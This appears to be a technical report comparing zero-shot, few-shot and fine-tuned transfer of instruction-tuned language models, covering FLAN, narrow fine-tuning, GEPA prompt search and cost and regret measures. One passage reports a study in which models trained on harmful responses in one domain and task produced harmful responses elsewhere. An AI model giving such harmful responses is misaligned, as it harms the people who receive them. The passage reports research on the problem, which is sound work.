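# Transfer of instruction-tuned language models across tasks and domains: zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned regimes compared

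## What is transferred, and what do zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned mean?

In machine learning, transfer means taking something learned on one dataset, the source, and using it on another, the target. The target may be a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. Transfer became an everyday concern with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A single model can sort emails, translate contracts and solve equations, so anyone who has found a good way to make it do one task will want to reuse that work for the next.

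A good score on the source is only weak evidence that a model will do well on the target. Machine learning researchers usually split a dataset into training and test parts because, as Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a model could memorise every training example, score perfectly on those and still fail on new ones. Testing on the second part can reveal memorisation, but both parts come from the same collection and share the same sort of text and labelling habits. A target may differ from the source in either respect.

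### Weights, prompts and instruction tuning

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The function has many adjustable values, called weights or parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion. Training adjusts these values until the function fits the data. Hanada compares training to fitting a straight line or a cubic curve through points on a graph, and sees no conceptual difference between them.

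After training, a model's weights normally don't change between requests, so anything specific to a request has to come through the prompt, the text the model receives. The prompt contains the instruction, the document to work on and perhaps some solved examples. Editing it takes little effort and affects only the calls that use it, but the effect can be large. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, reports that some formatting choices can reduce a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

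Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses huge amounts of ordinary text to produce a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

Instruction tuning produces that change by training the model further on tasks phrased as instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) describes how this was done for FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. The team gathered 62 public datasets covering twelve kinds of task and wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. A template turns a record into a request. For example, a film review labelled "positive" becomes a question about whether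 the review is positive or negative, followed by the permitted answers, and the label becomes the answer the model learns to give. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, such as by asking for a film review. The team then pooled the datasets, taking at most 30,000 examples from each so that large datasets would not dominate, and chose a template at random for each example. Training on this mixture took about 60 hours on Google's own chips. Afterwards, the model can attempt a task that was not in the mixture from a written instruction alone. Wei and colleagues tested this ability by keeping whole kinds of task out of the training.

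Researchers disagree about how much of that ability is new and how much the base model already had. Hanada describes LIMA, an experiment that tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompt and response, compared with about a million examples in FLAN's mixture. The tuned model answered well, and the LIMA team took this as support for their view that almost all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Lambert thinks that goes too far. He argues that a few thousand examples can change a model's manner and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but those gains do not always extend to harder skills, and training on mathematics problems has since raised base models' scores on a suite of reasoning tests. The dispute matters for transfer because a well-chosen prompt may be enough to bring out an ability on the target if it is already in the weights, but is unlikely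 to supply one that is missing.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. Each training example pairs a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The loss is small when the model finds the given answer likely. Tokens of the prompt do not count towards it, so the model learns to write responses and not queries. Instruction tuning is SFT in this sense. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes the building of a model for statistics, notes that the objective is the same and that the difference lies in the data. Fine-tuning on a single source dataset therefore uses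 the same machinery as FLAN did, on a much narrower diet.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no answers to copy, only a way of scoring attempts. Its vocabulary is older than language models. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation, and Lambert illustrates it with a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the desired temperature and that arrives, by trial and error, at the policy of heating when the room is cold. With a language model the action is usually a whole response, the policy is the model itself, and one complete attempt together with its score is a rollout. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a mechanical check such as whether the final number is right. For the simplest version, Hanada derives the direction in which to move the weights so as to raise the average reward $\bar R$:

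$$\nabla_\theta \bar R = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The second factor in the brackets is the same one that SFT uses, but the model now generates $y$ itself, and the reward sets the weight of each $y$ in the sum. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula makes the right attempts more likely and skips the others, so the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right. Practical algorithms add safeguards because a large step on a noisy estimate can ruin a model. PPO, a common algorithm, removes any gain from changing a response's probability by more than about 20% at a time.

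### What moves from source to target

The simplest thing to transfer is a fixed prompt, either written by hand or found by an optimiser that tries candidates on scored examples. *GEPA* (2025) describes an optimiser that collects rollouts, uses a language model to diagnose in words what went wrong, and then proposes and tests revised prompts. A person can read and correct the resulting prompt. It can also be used with a different model, which *Prompt-MII* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes as an advantage over fine-tuning.

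Xiao and colleagues transfer a policy that writes a new prompt for each target dataset. They trained a model by RL on 3,430 text-classification datasets. For each dataset, the model wrote an instruction from some labelled examples. A separate, frozen copy of the model then used that instruction to label 20 further examples, and the score of those labels was the reward. Given a new dataset, the trained model writes an instruction in a single pass, without a search.

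Finally, training on the source can change the answering model's own weights, which are then used on the target. Training may change all of the weights. Alternatively, as *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025), a survey of instruction tuning, explains, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) and similar methods adjust only small task-specific parts and keep the pretrained weights frozen. In either case, nobody can read the learned rule directly from the trained weights.

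### The three regimes

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave definitions that fit the three regimes here and ordered them by how much task-specific data each relies on. In the zero-shot regime, the prompt contains an instruction but no solved examples from the target. This is convenient but sometimes hard even for people. For example, a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash doesn't specify which columns to include. In the few-shot regime, the prompt also contains some solved target examples, and the weights don't change. This is usually called in-context learning. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples, while Xiao and colleagues, five years later, allowed 32,000 tokens. In the fine-tuned regime, further training has changed the weights, typically using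 thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

Every instruction-tuned model has already had some fine-tuning. The fine-tuned regime refers to training after that, usually on the source alone. It can overlap with prompting. *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) trains a speech model on some tasks and tests it on others, and allows any number of examples in the test prompt, including none. Such results belong to the fine-tuned regime because the weights have changed, but a comparison is fair only if it also reports the number of examples.

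Researchers use "zero-shot" for two different conditions. It can mean that the prompt contains no examples, as it does for Brown and colleagues, or that the transferred item has not been adapted to the target, however much it was trained on the source. In computer vision, the term meant recognising kinds of object absent from training until *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) widened it to cover unseen datasets. *SAMPLe* (2026) follows that usage for prompts learned on ImageNet photos and tested on ten other image datasets. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies the term to model weights trained with one optimisation program and then used with others.

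Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, distinguish zero-shot generalisation, where a general model is applied to a task it was never trained on, from zero-shot transfer, where a model trained on one dataset is applied to another without further training. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) argues that language models train on so much text that many supposedly new tasks fall within the range of their training data, so even zero-shot generalisation may not involve a new task.

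This report uses "zero-shot" narrowly, to mean that the prompt contains no solved examples from the target and the instruction-tuned model's weights are unchanged. A model trained on the source and then applied unchanged to the target is classed as fine-tuned and unadapted, even if its developers call it zero-shot.

### Support tickets at two companies

Suppose a web-hosting company wants to sort its support tickets into "urgent" and "can wait". Its staff test prompts on old tickets and choose one that marks a ticket as urgent if the customer's site is down. A payroll company then borrows the prompt. Two days before payday, it receives a ticket that reads, "My new bank details haven't gone through yet, is that a problem?" The payroll staff would call this urgent because the wages are about to go to the wrong account. But the model, working zero-shot with the borrowed prompt, will probably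 answer "can wait" because no site is down.

In the few-shot regime, the payroll company adds eight of its own tickets to the prompt, with the labels its staff gave them. If two of the eight concern bank details shortly before payday, the model has a pattern to follow. For kinds of ticket not among the eight, it still has only the hosting company's rule and its general sense of the word "urgent".

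For the fine-tuned regime, suppose instead that the hosting company trained the model on 5,000 labelled tickets. With SFT, the model would learn to reproduce the staff's labels. With RL, it might write a few lines of reasoning before each label and receive a reward when the label matched. Either way, the weights now encode the hosting company's criteria for urgency, and the payroll company can no longer remove them by deleting the sentence about sites being down. It can write a new instruction, which the model may not follow, or continue training the model on its own tickets.

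A prompt-writing policy trained on the ticket collections of many firms would instead receive perhaps twenty labelled payroll tickets and write a new instruction, ideally one that mentions payday. The policy needs target examples only once, to write the instruction, which the answering model then uses.

The problem with "urgent" is common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists field-specific labelling schemes among the situations in which zero-shot prompting fails. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, reports F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, for classifying violent attacks. On bombings, a zero-shot Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.95, level with two smaller fine-tuned models. On attacks that human coders had labelled "Unknown", three zero-shot models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the fine-tuned models scored 0.65 and 0.61. The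 word "explosion" means much the same to everyone, but what counted as "Unknown" depended on those particular coders. The fine-tuned models were trained on those coders' labels, so their lead is evidence for the value of labels from the target task, not for the value of transferring weights from elsewhere.

Such a habit can also be stated in the prompt instead of being trained into the weights. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) examines 34 test sets on which a general model fell short of a published method, and lists unstated labelling conventions as one possible cause. If accuracy recovers once the prompt states the convention, that is a sign of this cause. At the payroll company, adding one sentence about payday might help as much as the eight examples, provided somebody there realises the rule needs writing down.

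The regimes also differ in when most of the computation happens. In tests by Xiao and colleagues with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a prompt with only an instruction averaged 531 tokens. Five examples brought the prompt to 2,451 tokens, and a hundred brought it to 11,531. A few-shot user sends those tokens with every question, whereas fine-tuning moves most of the computation to the training run.

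| Regime | What changes | Target data needed | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The wording of the prompt; the weights stay fixed | No solved examples | Before use, if someone optimises the prompt on the source; each call then carries only the instruction |
| Few-shot | The prompt, which now includes solved target examples; the weights stay fixed | From a few labelled examples to a hundred or so | At every call, and more with each added example |
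| Fine-tuned | The weights of the answering model, in whole or in part | None if the source-trained weights go over unadapted; labelled examples or scorable questions if training continues on the target | Mostly before use, in training and in storing the new weights; the prompt can then stay short |

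## How does a change of task differ from a change of domain?

The payroll company kept the hosting company's two labels, but the subject matter and the rule for choosing between the labels both changed. Most people would overlook the change in the rule because the labels stayed the same. Researchers call a change of subject matter a change of domain and a change in the rule a change of task, but they use both words so loosely that two "cross-domain" results can measure quite different things.

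### The definitions from transfer learning

The standard definitions come from Pan and Yang, in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, written about a decade before GPT-3. A domain is a pair

$$\mathcal{D} = \{\mathcal{X}, P(X)\},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the space of possible inputs and $P(X)$ gives the probability of each. A task is a pair

$$\mathcal{T} = \{\mathcal{Y}, P(Y \mid X)\},$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible outputs and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the rule that links outputs to inputs.

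Two domains can differ in their input space or in the distribution of inputs. In Pan and Yang's running example of sorting documents, a change of language changes the input space, while a change of topic changes only the distribution. Two tasks can differ in their outputs, as when the source has two classes and the target has ten, or only in the rule that assigns outputs to inputs, as with the payroll tickets.

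The distinction mattered to Pan and Yang because it determined what data a user needed. If only the domain changes, labelled source data may be enough. If the task changes, the user needs some labelled target data to show the model the new rule. Instruction-tuned models weaken that requirement because the user can also state the rule in words.

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers and sorted their experiments by which part of the data had changed. They call it covariate shift when $P(X)$ changes but the rule that maps inputs to outputs does not, label shift when the rule changes, and full shift when both change. They acknowledge that "domain" has no precise definition, but it broadly means a collection of texts with its own topics or style. A change of domain can also change the rule. In their example, "it doesn't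 run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review.

### One grid, with real scores

Suppose the source task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. Changing the texts, the question or both gives the other three cells of a grid. The new question here is whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called entailment.

| | Same task: sentiment | New task: entailment |
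|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | The source | Does "I left after twenty minutes" imply that the reviewer saw the ending? |
| Other texts | Is this review of a kettle positive or negative? | Does "either party may terminate on 30 days' notice" imply that the tenant can leave tomorrow? |

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, report scores for settings close to three of these cells. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter base Llama model on 10,000 IMDB film reviews and then tested it on other datasets.

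| Target | What differs from the source | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Only the examples | 51.45 | 91.45 |
| Flipkart product reviews | Domain, plus a "neutral" label on about 5% of reviews | 63.55 | 85.55 |
| Amazon product reviews | Domain, plus five star ratings in place of two labels | 31.80 | 31.40 |
| MNLI entailment | Task and domain | 33.30 | 34.00 |

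The Flipkart result is weaker evidence of cross-domain transfer than it looks, because about 81% of Flipkart reviews are positive and a model that always answered "positive" would score nearly as well. The Amazon result is more informative. The texts are also product reviews, and the question is still how satisfied the customer was, but the model was trained to choose between two answers and now had to choose among five. By Pan and Yang's definition that is a new task, and the benefit of training disappeared as completely as it did on entailment, where guessing among three labels scores 33.3%.

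### Why an instruction blurs the line

A conventional sentiment classifier has no way of learning that the question has changed. It receives a text and returns a sentiment. An instruction-tuned model receives the question along with the text. *CITB* (2023), a benchmark for models that learn one set of instructions after another, writes such a model as a function

$$f: I^t \times \mathcal{X}^t \to \mathcal{Y}^t,$$

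where $I^t$ is the instruction for task $t$. The rule is now $P(y \mid i, x)$, with the instruction $i$ as part of the input. A new task then becomes an unfamiliar value of $i$, much as a new domain is an unfamiliar kind of $x$. Hupkes and colleagues make the same point: putting the task into the prompt converts label shift into a kind of shift that a model can handle without more training. Adding "this is a review of mascara" does the same for a change of domain.

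The conversion works only if the instruction contains the rule. If both companies write "sort these tickets by urgency" but define urgency differently, the same input can require different answers, and no model can satisfy both companies. The model also has to follow the instruction, and narrow fine-tuning can train it to ignore instructions.

For a model that reads and writes text, every input and output is a string, so a mathematics problem and a programming problem formally have the same $\mathcal{X}$ and the same $\mathcal{Y}$. This may help explain why many recent papers call mathematics and coding "domains", although the answer to one is a number and the answer to the other is a program that runs. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of RL for agents, uses the word this way in describing earlier work by Cheng and colleagues (the GURU study) and by Huan and colleagues as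 cross-domain research. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) lists six domains, including open-ended trivia questions, five-way multiple choice about legal holdings, three-way sentiment in financial news and a yes-or-no judgement on whether code is vulnerable.

That usage is harmless in tests of whether training on one skill damages another. It is little help to someone who wants to move a ticket classifier to a new industry, because when the subject, the question and the form of the answer all change together, any of them could have caused a fall in the score.

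*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) defines domain and task in a way that suits prompted models. The domain is the topic of the prompt, such as medicine or sport, and the task is the function of the response, such as giving advice or summarising. In the strict sense, a cross-domain test therefore changes the topic and keeps the function of the response fixed.

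### How far away is the test?

"Held-out" means only that something was kept out of training, whether a few rows of a spreadsheet or an entire kind of problem. The cases below are ordered from nearest to farthest from the training data, again for a model trained on the sentiment of film reviews.

| Held-out test | Example | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | IMDB reviews left out of training | The source of the texts, the labels and the rule |
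| Harder variants | Sarcastic reviews, or reviews that praise the acting and damn the film | The labels and the rule, though the usual clues may mislead |
| New dataset of the same task | Product reviews | The labels and most of the rule |
| New instruction types | "Give the verdict, then quote the sentence that decided it" | The underlying skill |
| New task family | Entailment | General command of language, and the habit of following instructions |

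In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) built three of these levels into one benchmark for Meta's OPT models. They grouped 1,991 tasks into more than 100 categories, then tested models on new examples from the training tasks, new datasets from familiar categories, and categories excluded from training. They use "task" and "dataset" interchangeably, so an "unseen task" in their paper may be just another sentiment dataset. New instruction types sit between these levels. IFBench, for example, tests requirements for an answer's form that differ from those common in training.

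The order reflects how much is new, not how many points a model will lose. Krishna and colleagues found that training on programming problems raised their model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 9.40 points, while training on Goat, a set of arithmetic exercises, raised it by only 3.64. They attribute this partly to length, since Goat's answers are very short, while code and worked solutions are both longer. The mix of labels in the training data can also change the score, even when the task and domain stay the same. A model trained on Flipkart reviews in their natural proportions scored 77.15% on IMDB, but the score was 57.80% after the researchers raised the share of negative reviews to about half.

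Where a test falls in the order also depends on what else was in the training data. *The Flan Collection* (2023), a successor to the FLAN project, held MMLU, a suite of 57 multiple-choice exams, out of training and used it as one of its tests. But the training data still included ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For a model trained on this data, MMLU is arguably closer to a new dataset of a familiar task than to a new task family.

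### FLAN as a cross-task test

FLAN set the pattern for testing the largest changes of task. Wei and colleagues grouped datasets into clusters by kind of task, and counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing from its cluster. Some earlier work had excluded only the dataset itself. Under the stricter rule, they had to train a separate model for each cluster they wanted to test. They also excluded closely related tasks from training. When they tested entailment, for example, they left out paraphrase detection, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing.

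FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with both models zero-shot, and on 10 it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. For these counts, Wei and colleagues used the FLAN prompt template that did best on a development set, which requires labelled target data. Their averages over all templates are a fairer guide to performance for users without such data.

GPT-3 is also a different model with different pretraining, so comparing FLAN with its own base model better shows what instruction tuning added. On RTE, an entailment dataset, FLAN averaged 78.3% and GPT-3 scored 63.5%, a difference of almost 15 points. But FLAN's base model had already reached 73.3%, so instruction tuning accounts for about 5 of those points. The gain over the base model was larger on IMDB, from 76.9% to 94.1%. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference datasets,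 because most of them amount to finishing a sentence, which the model had already learned to do in pretraining.

Cross-task transfer fell far short of training on the target task. On MNLI, FLAN averaged 51.1%, while a much smaller model trained on MNLI examples reached 92.2%.

Wei and colleagues then varied the training to find the source of the gains. The variety of tasks seems to have mattered more than variety in the wording of the instructions. When they held out three clusters and added up to seven others to the training mixture, the average score on the held-out clusters kept rising and had not levelled off by the seventh, although the sentiment cluster contributed almost nothing. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved the average by almost 10%. Writing ten templates per dataset instead of one made little difference, and none when there were four datasets per cluster.

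Another experiment removed the instructions from training. FLAN averaged 55.2 across four held-out kinds of task. A model trained on bare inputs and outputs averaged 37.3, and one trained with only the task and dataset names in place of instructions averaged 47.0 at best. So practice on many tasks does not explain the whole gain. The model also has to learn to use the instruction to identify the task, which is assumed in the notation $P(y \mid i, x)$.

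The effect of instruction tuning on unseen tasks also depended on model size. It helped models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but hurt those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity.

### What narrow fine-tuning does

FLAN shows what happens after training on dozens of datasets, but most people who fine-tune a model have only one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied that situation in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Two of their five tasks were generation tasks, in which the model writes free text (summarising an article, and writing a question to fit a given answer). The other three were classification tasks (sentiment, paraphrase detection and entailment). For each task they trained the model on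 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples from a single dataset, then tested it on similar and dissimilar datasets for the same task, and on the other tasks. They scored classification by accuracy and generation by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

On similar data, the fine-tuned models with no examples in the prompt generally did better than the original model with several. Sentiment was the exception, probably because the original model was already good at it.

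Models trained on paraphrase or entailment consistently beat the original model on new, dissimilar datasets of the same task, and sentiment models roughly matched it. Models trained to summarise or to write questions did worse than the original on all four new datasets, however many examples the prompt contained.

Yang and colleagues attribute the split to the outputs. A classifier chooses from a short fixed list, so it can apply what it has learned to new texts, while the range of possible summaries is vast and differs between datasets. This explanation fits the formal definitions fairly well. For classification, Yang and colleagues kept the outputs constant by converting Yelp's star ratings into "positive" and "negative" before testing. (Krishna and colleagues left Amazon's five ratings as they were, and saw no transfer.) Nobody standardized the summaries in a similar way. XSum, the training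 set, pairs each news article with a single sentence, while CNN/DailyMail, one of the test sets, pairs it with several. A model that has learned to write one sentence will do badly on CNN/DailyMail even if it understands the article. The experiment is therefore partly a change of task, although it is labelled as a change of domain.

When the task changed, models trained on classification almost completely failed at generation. Their ROUGE-L scores were close to zero, and they mostly wrote a classification label when asked for a summary. Training on generation generally did little harm to classification, and training on summaries considerably improved entailment.

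Two features of the set-up may exaggerate that contrast. In the classification tests, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model could not fail by writing something else, as it could in the generation tests. Every prompt also began with the same characters, "###", which may have led the models to treat any request as the task they had trained on. When Yang and colleagues removed these characters, the sentiment-trained model began to produce usable summaries, though it still could not write questions.

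Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy: putting one or two solved examples in front of each training input. For generation tasks, this improved results on both new datasets and new tasks. On PeerRead, a dataset of scientific papers and their reviews, the model trained with one example per input outperformed the original. The weights also moved less from their starting values (by an average of $8.03 \times 10^{-5}$ instead of $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ after training on XSum), which is consistent with the model forgetting less. For classification, the remedy usually gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that the model learned to copy labels from the examples instead of inferring them from the text.

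### What later work has confirmed or changed

FLAN's main result has held up. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), a benchmark of more than 1,600 tasks, found that instruction-tuned models generally beat their untuned counterparts on unseen tasks but still trailed supervised training by a sizable margin. One model, T0, barely improved on its base, perhaps because its training prompts were written in a different style from the benchmark's. The size threshold has held up less well. Wei and colleagues cite a gain at 11 billion parameters, and instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion are now standard. The harm they saw at 8 billion was probably due to their model and training mixture.

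Classification training does not always make generation collapse, either. Krishna and colleagues found that scores on GSM8K, which requires written working, rose after training on sentiment labels, by 4.81 points with Flipkart, 3.19 with Amazon and 3.00 with IMDB. Their classification training used LoRA and mostly preserved the length of the model's answers on other tasks. However, training on mathematics lowered the Flipkart score by 17.45 points, and training on entailment lowered it from 63.55% to 5.85%. Pan and Yang call such harm negative transfer.

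Askin and colleagues varied task and domain independently, which none of the experiments above does. They used instruction-tuned models but measured the spread of bad behaviour, not accuracy. They crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), trained a model on harmful responses from one of the twelve combinations, and counted harmful but coherent responses in all twelve. The behaviour spread readily to new domains and less evenly to new tasks, and was usually strongest where the task matched the training data.

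Some of that pattern could arise because a request for financial advice leaves more room for harm than a request for a summary. To check, Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which they could set the similarity of domains and of tasks separately. In this language, "misaligned" meant only the second of two equally valid answers. The trained behaviour remained substantial in new domains when the task stayed the same but fell sharply when the task changed, even between similar domains.

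## How are performance and query cost measured after a transfer?

Most of the experiments so far compared a model's score before and after training. Someone deciding whether to reuse a prompt also needs to know how well a prompt made for the target would have done, and what each option would cost.

### Gain, regret and the generalisation gap

Let $J_T(p)$ be the average score on the target $T$ with prompt or policy $p$. Let $p_0$ be the seed prompt, $p_S$ the prompt or policy learned on the source, and $p_T$ the one that a search finds when it runs on the target itself. The transfer gain is

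$$G = J_T(p_S) - J_T(p_0),$$

and the target regret is

$$R = J_T(p_T) - J_T(p_S).$$

Gain is performance after transfer minus performance without optimisation, and regret is performance after direct optimisation minus performance after transfer. Their sum is the improvement that direct optimisation would have brought.

A transfer can have a positive gain and a large regret at once. *GEPA* optimised a prompt for AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with the small model Qwen3 8B answering the questions, and then tested the prompt on GPT-4.1 Mini with 30 problems, each asked five times. GPT-4.1 Mini got 74 of the 150 answers right with the seed prompt, 79 with the transferred prompt and 89 with a prompt optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The gain was therefore 3.3 percentage points, a third of the improvement from optimising on GPT-4.1 Mini, and the regret was 6.7 points.

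Even that third is uncertain. Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, ran a seed prompt five times on the same benchmark and model. The 95% confidence interval for its average score was 44.0% to 49.3%, which is wider than the gain.

This example changes only the model, but the same formulas apply when the dataset changes. The other rows below come from *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), who optimised prompts with a cheap model answering and then used them on more expensive models. In HoVer, a system has to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim, and in HotpotQA it has to answer questions that need facts from several articles.

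| Benchmark and model | Seed prompt (%) | Transferred prompt (%) | Optimised directly (%) | Gain | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49.3 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| HoVer, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.6 | 59.4 | 50.4 | 19.8 | −9.0 |
| IFBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.1 | 69.7 | 71.2 | −3.4 | 1.5 |

The regret on HotpotQA is negative because direct optimisation, which is also a search, found a worse prompt than the search on the cheap model did. On IFBench, the regret is only 1.5, but the seed prompt beat both optimised prompts. Judging a transfer therefore requires both the regret and a comparison with the seed prompt.

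The generalisation gap is a different quantity, and researchers measure it entirely on the source:

$$\text{gap} = J_S^{\text{test}}(p_S) - J_S^{\text{val}}(p_S).$$

The validation score, $J_S^{\text{val}}$, comes from the questions the optimiser used to choose among candidates. The gap tends to be negative because the best candidate's validation score is usually partly due to luck. The GEPA paper reports that its optimiser's instructions held up better on test questions than prompts built around solved examples, reversing an earlier finding. But the formula for the gap includes no score from the target, so a prompt can have a small gap and a large regret.

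### Three kinds of cost

Suppose that $m$ targets share what a model or optimiser learned on the source, and that users put $N$ questions to one of those targets. The cost for that target is

$$C = \frac{C_{\text{source}}}{m} + C_{\text{adapt}} + N\,c_{\text{serve}}.$$

$C_{\text{source}}$ is the cost of the search or training on the source. $C_{\text{adapt}}$ is the cost of work done only for this target, such as labelling tickets, writing a new instruction or training further. $c_{\text{serve}}$ is the cost of answering one question. $C_{\text{adapt}}$ is zero for the payroll company that borrows a prompt unchanged. If the company adds eight of its own tickets to the prompt, $C_{\text{adapt}}$ becomes the one-time cost of labelling them, and $c_{\text{serve}}$ rises slightly because the prompt is longer.

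*AI Agents That Matter* (2024), a critique of AI agent evaluation, similarly divides costs into fixed and variable. It illustrates this with a search for solved examples to put in a HotpotQA prompt. The researchers made the search favour short examples as well as accurate ones, which cut the cost per question by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama 3 70B, at about the same accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the extra searching after 1,350 questions.

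Papers often give the cost of a search in rollouts, but rollouts vary in price. Dumitrescu and colleagues estimate that a GEPA search on AIME took 1,839 rollouts and cost \$17.70, while one on HotpotQA took 6,871 rollouts and cost \$13.90. Mathematics problems lead to long answers, and GPT-4.1 Mini, the model used, costs four times as much per output token as per input token.

Dollar costs have the opposite weakness, since they depend on the price list. Oved and colleagues priced GPT-5.6 Luna at \$1 per million input tokens, while *EnvOpt* (2026) lists it at \$0.20. *AI Agents That Matter* recommends publishing token counts beside the dollar figures so that readers can apply current prices.

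Studies also differ in which calls they count. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports one figure for the task model's rollouts alone and another that adds calls to the model proposing changes. Neither includes serving. *P^2O* (2026), which combines prompt search with RL, counts reflection and validation towards the same budget as rollouts. Budgets for the same baseline optimiser vary too. GEPA made 150 calls per dataset in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, where their own trained model made one, while *RLPE* (2026), a study of another prompt-writing model, ran GEPA at its highest budget setting.

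Regret can be expressed in dollars once the price of a search is known. If the regret of 6.7 points on AIME is real, GPT-4.1 Mini gets about 67 fewer answers right per 1,000 questions with the transferred prompt than with one found by direct search. The direct search costs \$17.70, or about 26 cents for each additional right answer over those 1,000 questions. That is cheap for most purposes if the user already has scored questions from the target, but collecting them may cost far more than the search.

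### How GEPA spends its calls

GEPA starts with a seed prompt and scores it on a validation set. In the HotpotQA system, one of the seed prompts only tells the model to write a second search query from the question and a summary of the first search. GEPA then repeats six steps.

1. Choose a candidate. For each validation question, GEPA notes which prompts in its pool have the best score. It drops prompts that another prompt dominates, then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on many questions.
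2. Run a small batch. The task model answers three training questions with the chosen prompt. The scoring code returns comments as well as scores, such as a list of the articles the system failed to find.
3. Reflect on the failures. A reflecting model, which may be the task model itself, reads the prompt, the attempts and the comments to work out what went wrong.
4. Rewrite. The same call produces a new version of the prompt. In a system with several prompts, GEPA changes one at a time.
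5. Re-test. The task model answers the same three questions with the new version. If the score has not improved, GEPA discards it.
6. Score the survivor. GEPA runs the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. For the second search query in HotpotQA, that prompt instructed the model to look for whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the query should name the region.

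The random choice in the first step seems to matter. Across four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA improved the average score by 12.44 points. A version that always revised the best prompt so far improved it by 6.05 points, because it tended to get stuck on one idea.

Most of the rollouts are used in the last step, scoring accepted rewrites on the validation set. On HotpotQA, which has 300 validation questions, each rewrite takes one call to the reflecting model and six rollouts, or 306 rollouts if it is accepted. The search needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on training questions to reach its best prompts. A whole search made between 17 and 92 calls to the reflecting model.

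### The rollout comparison with reinforcement learning

The GEPA paper compares its optimiser with GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. GRPO made twelve attempts at each of four questions per training step, for a total of 24,000 rollouts over 500 steps. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, depending on the benchmark. Both started from Qwen3 8B, and GRPO updated the model's weights using LoRA.

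The average score across six benchmarks was 45.23 before optimisation, 48.91 after GRPO and 54.85 after GEPA. The main results are GEPA's lead of about 6 points over GRPO and its reported use of up to 35 times fewer rollouts.

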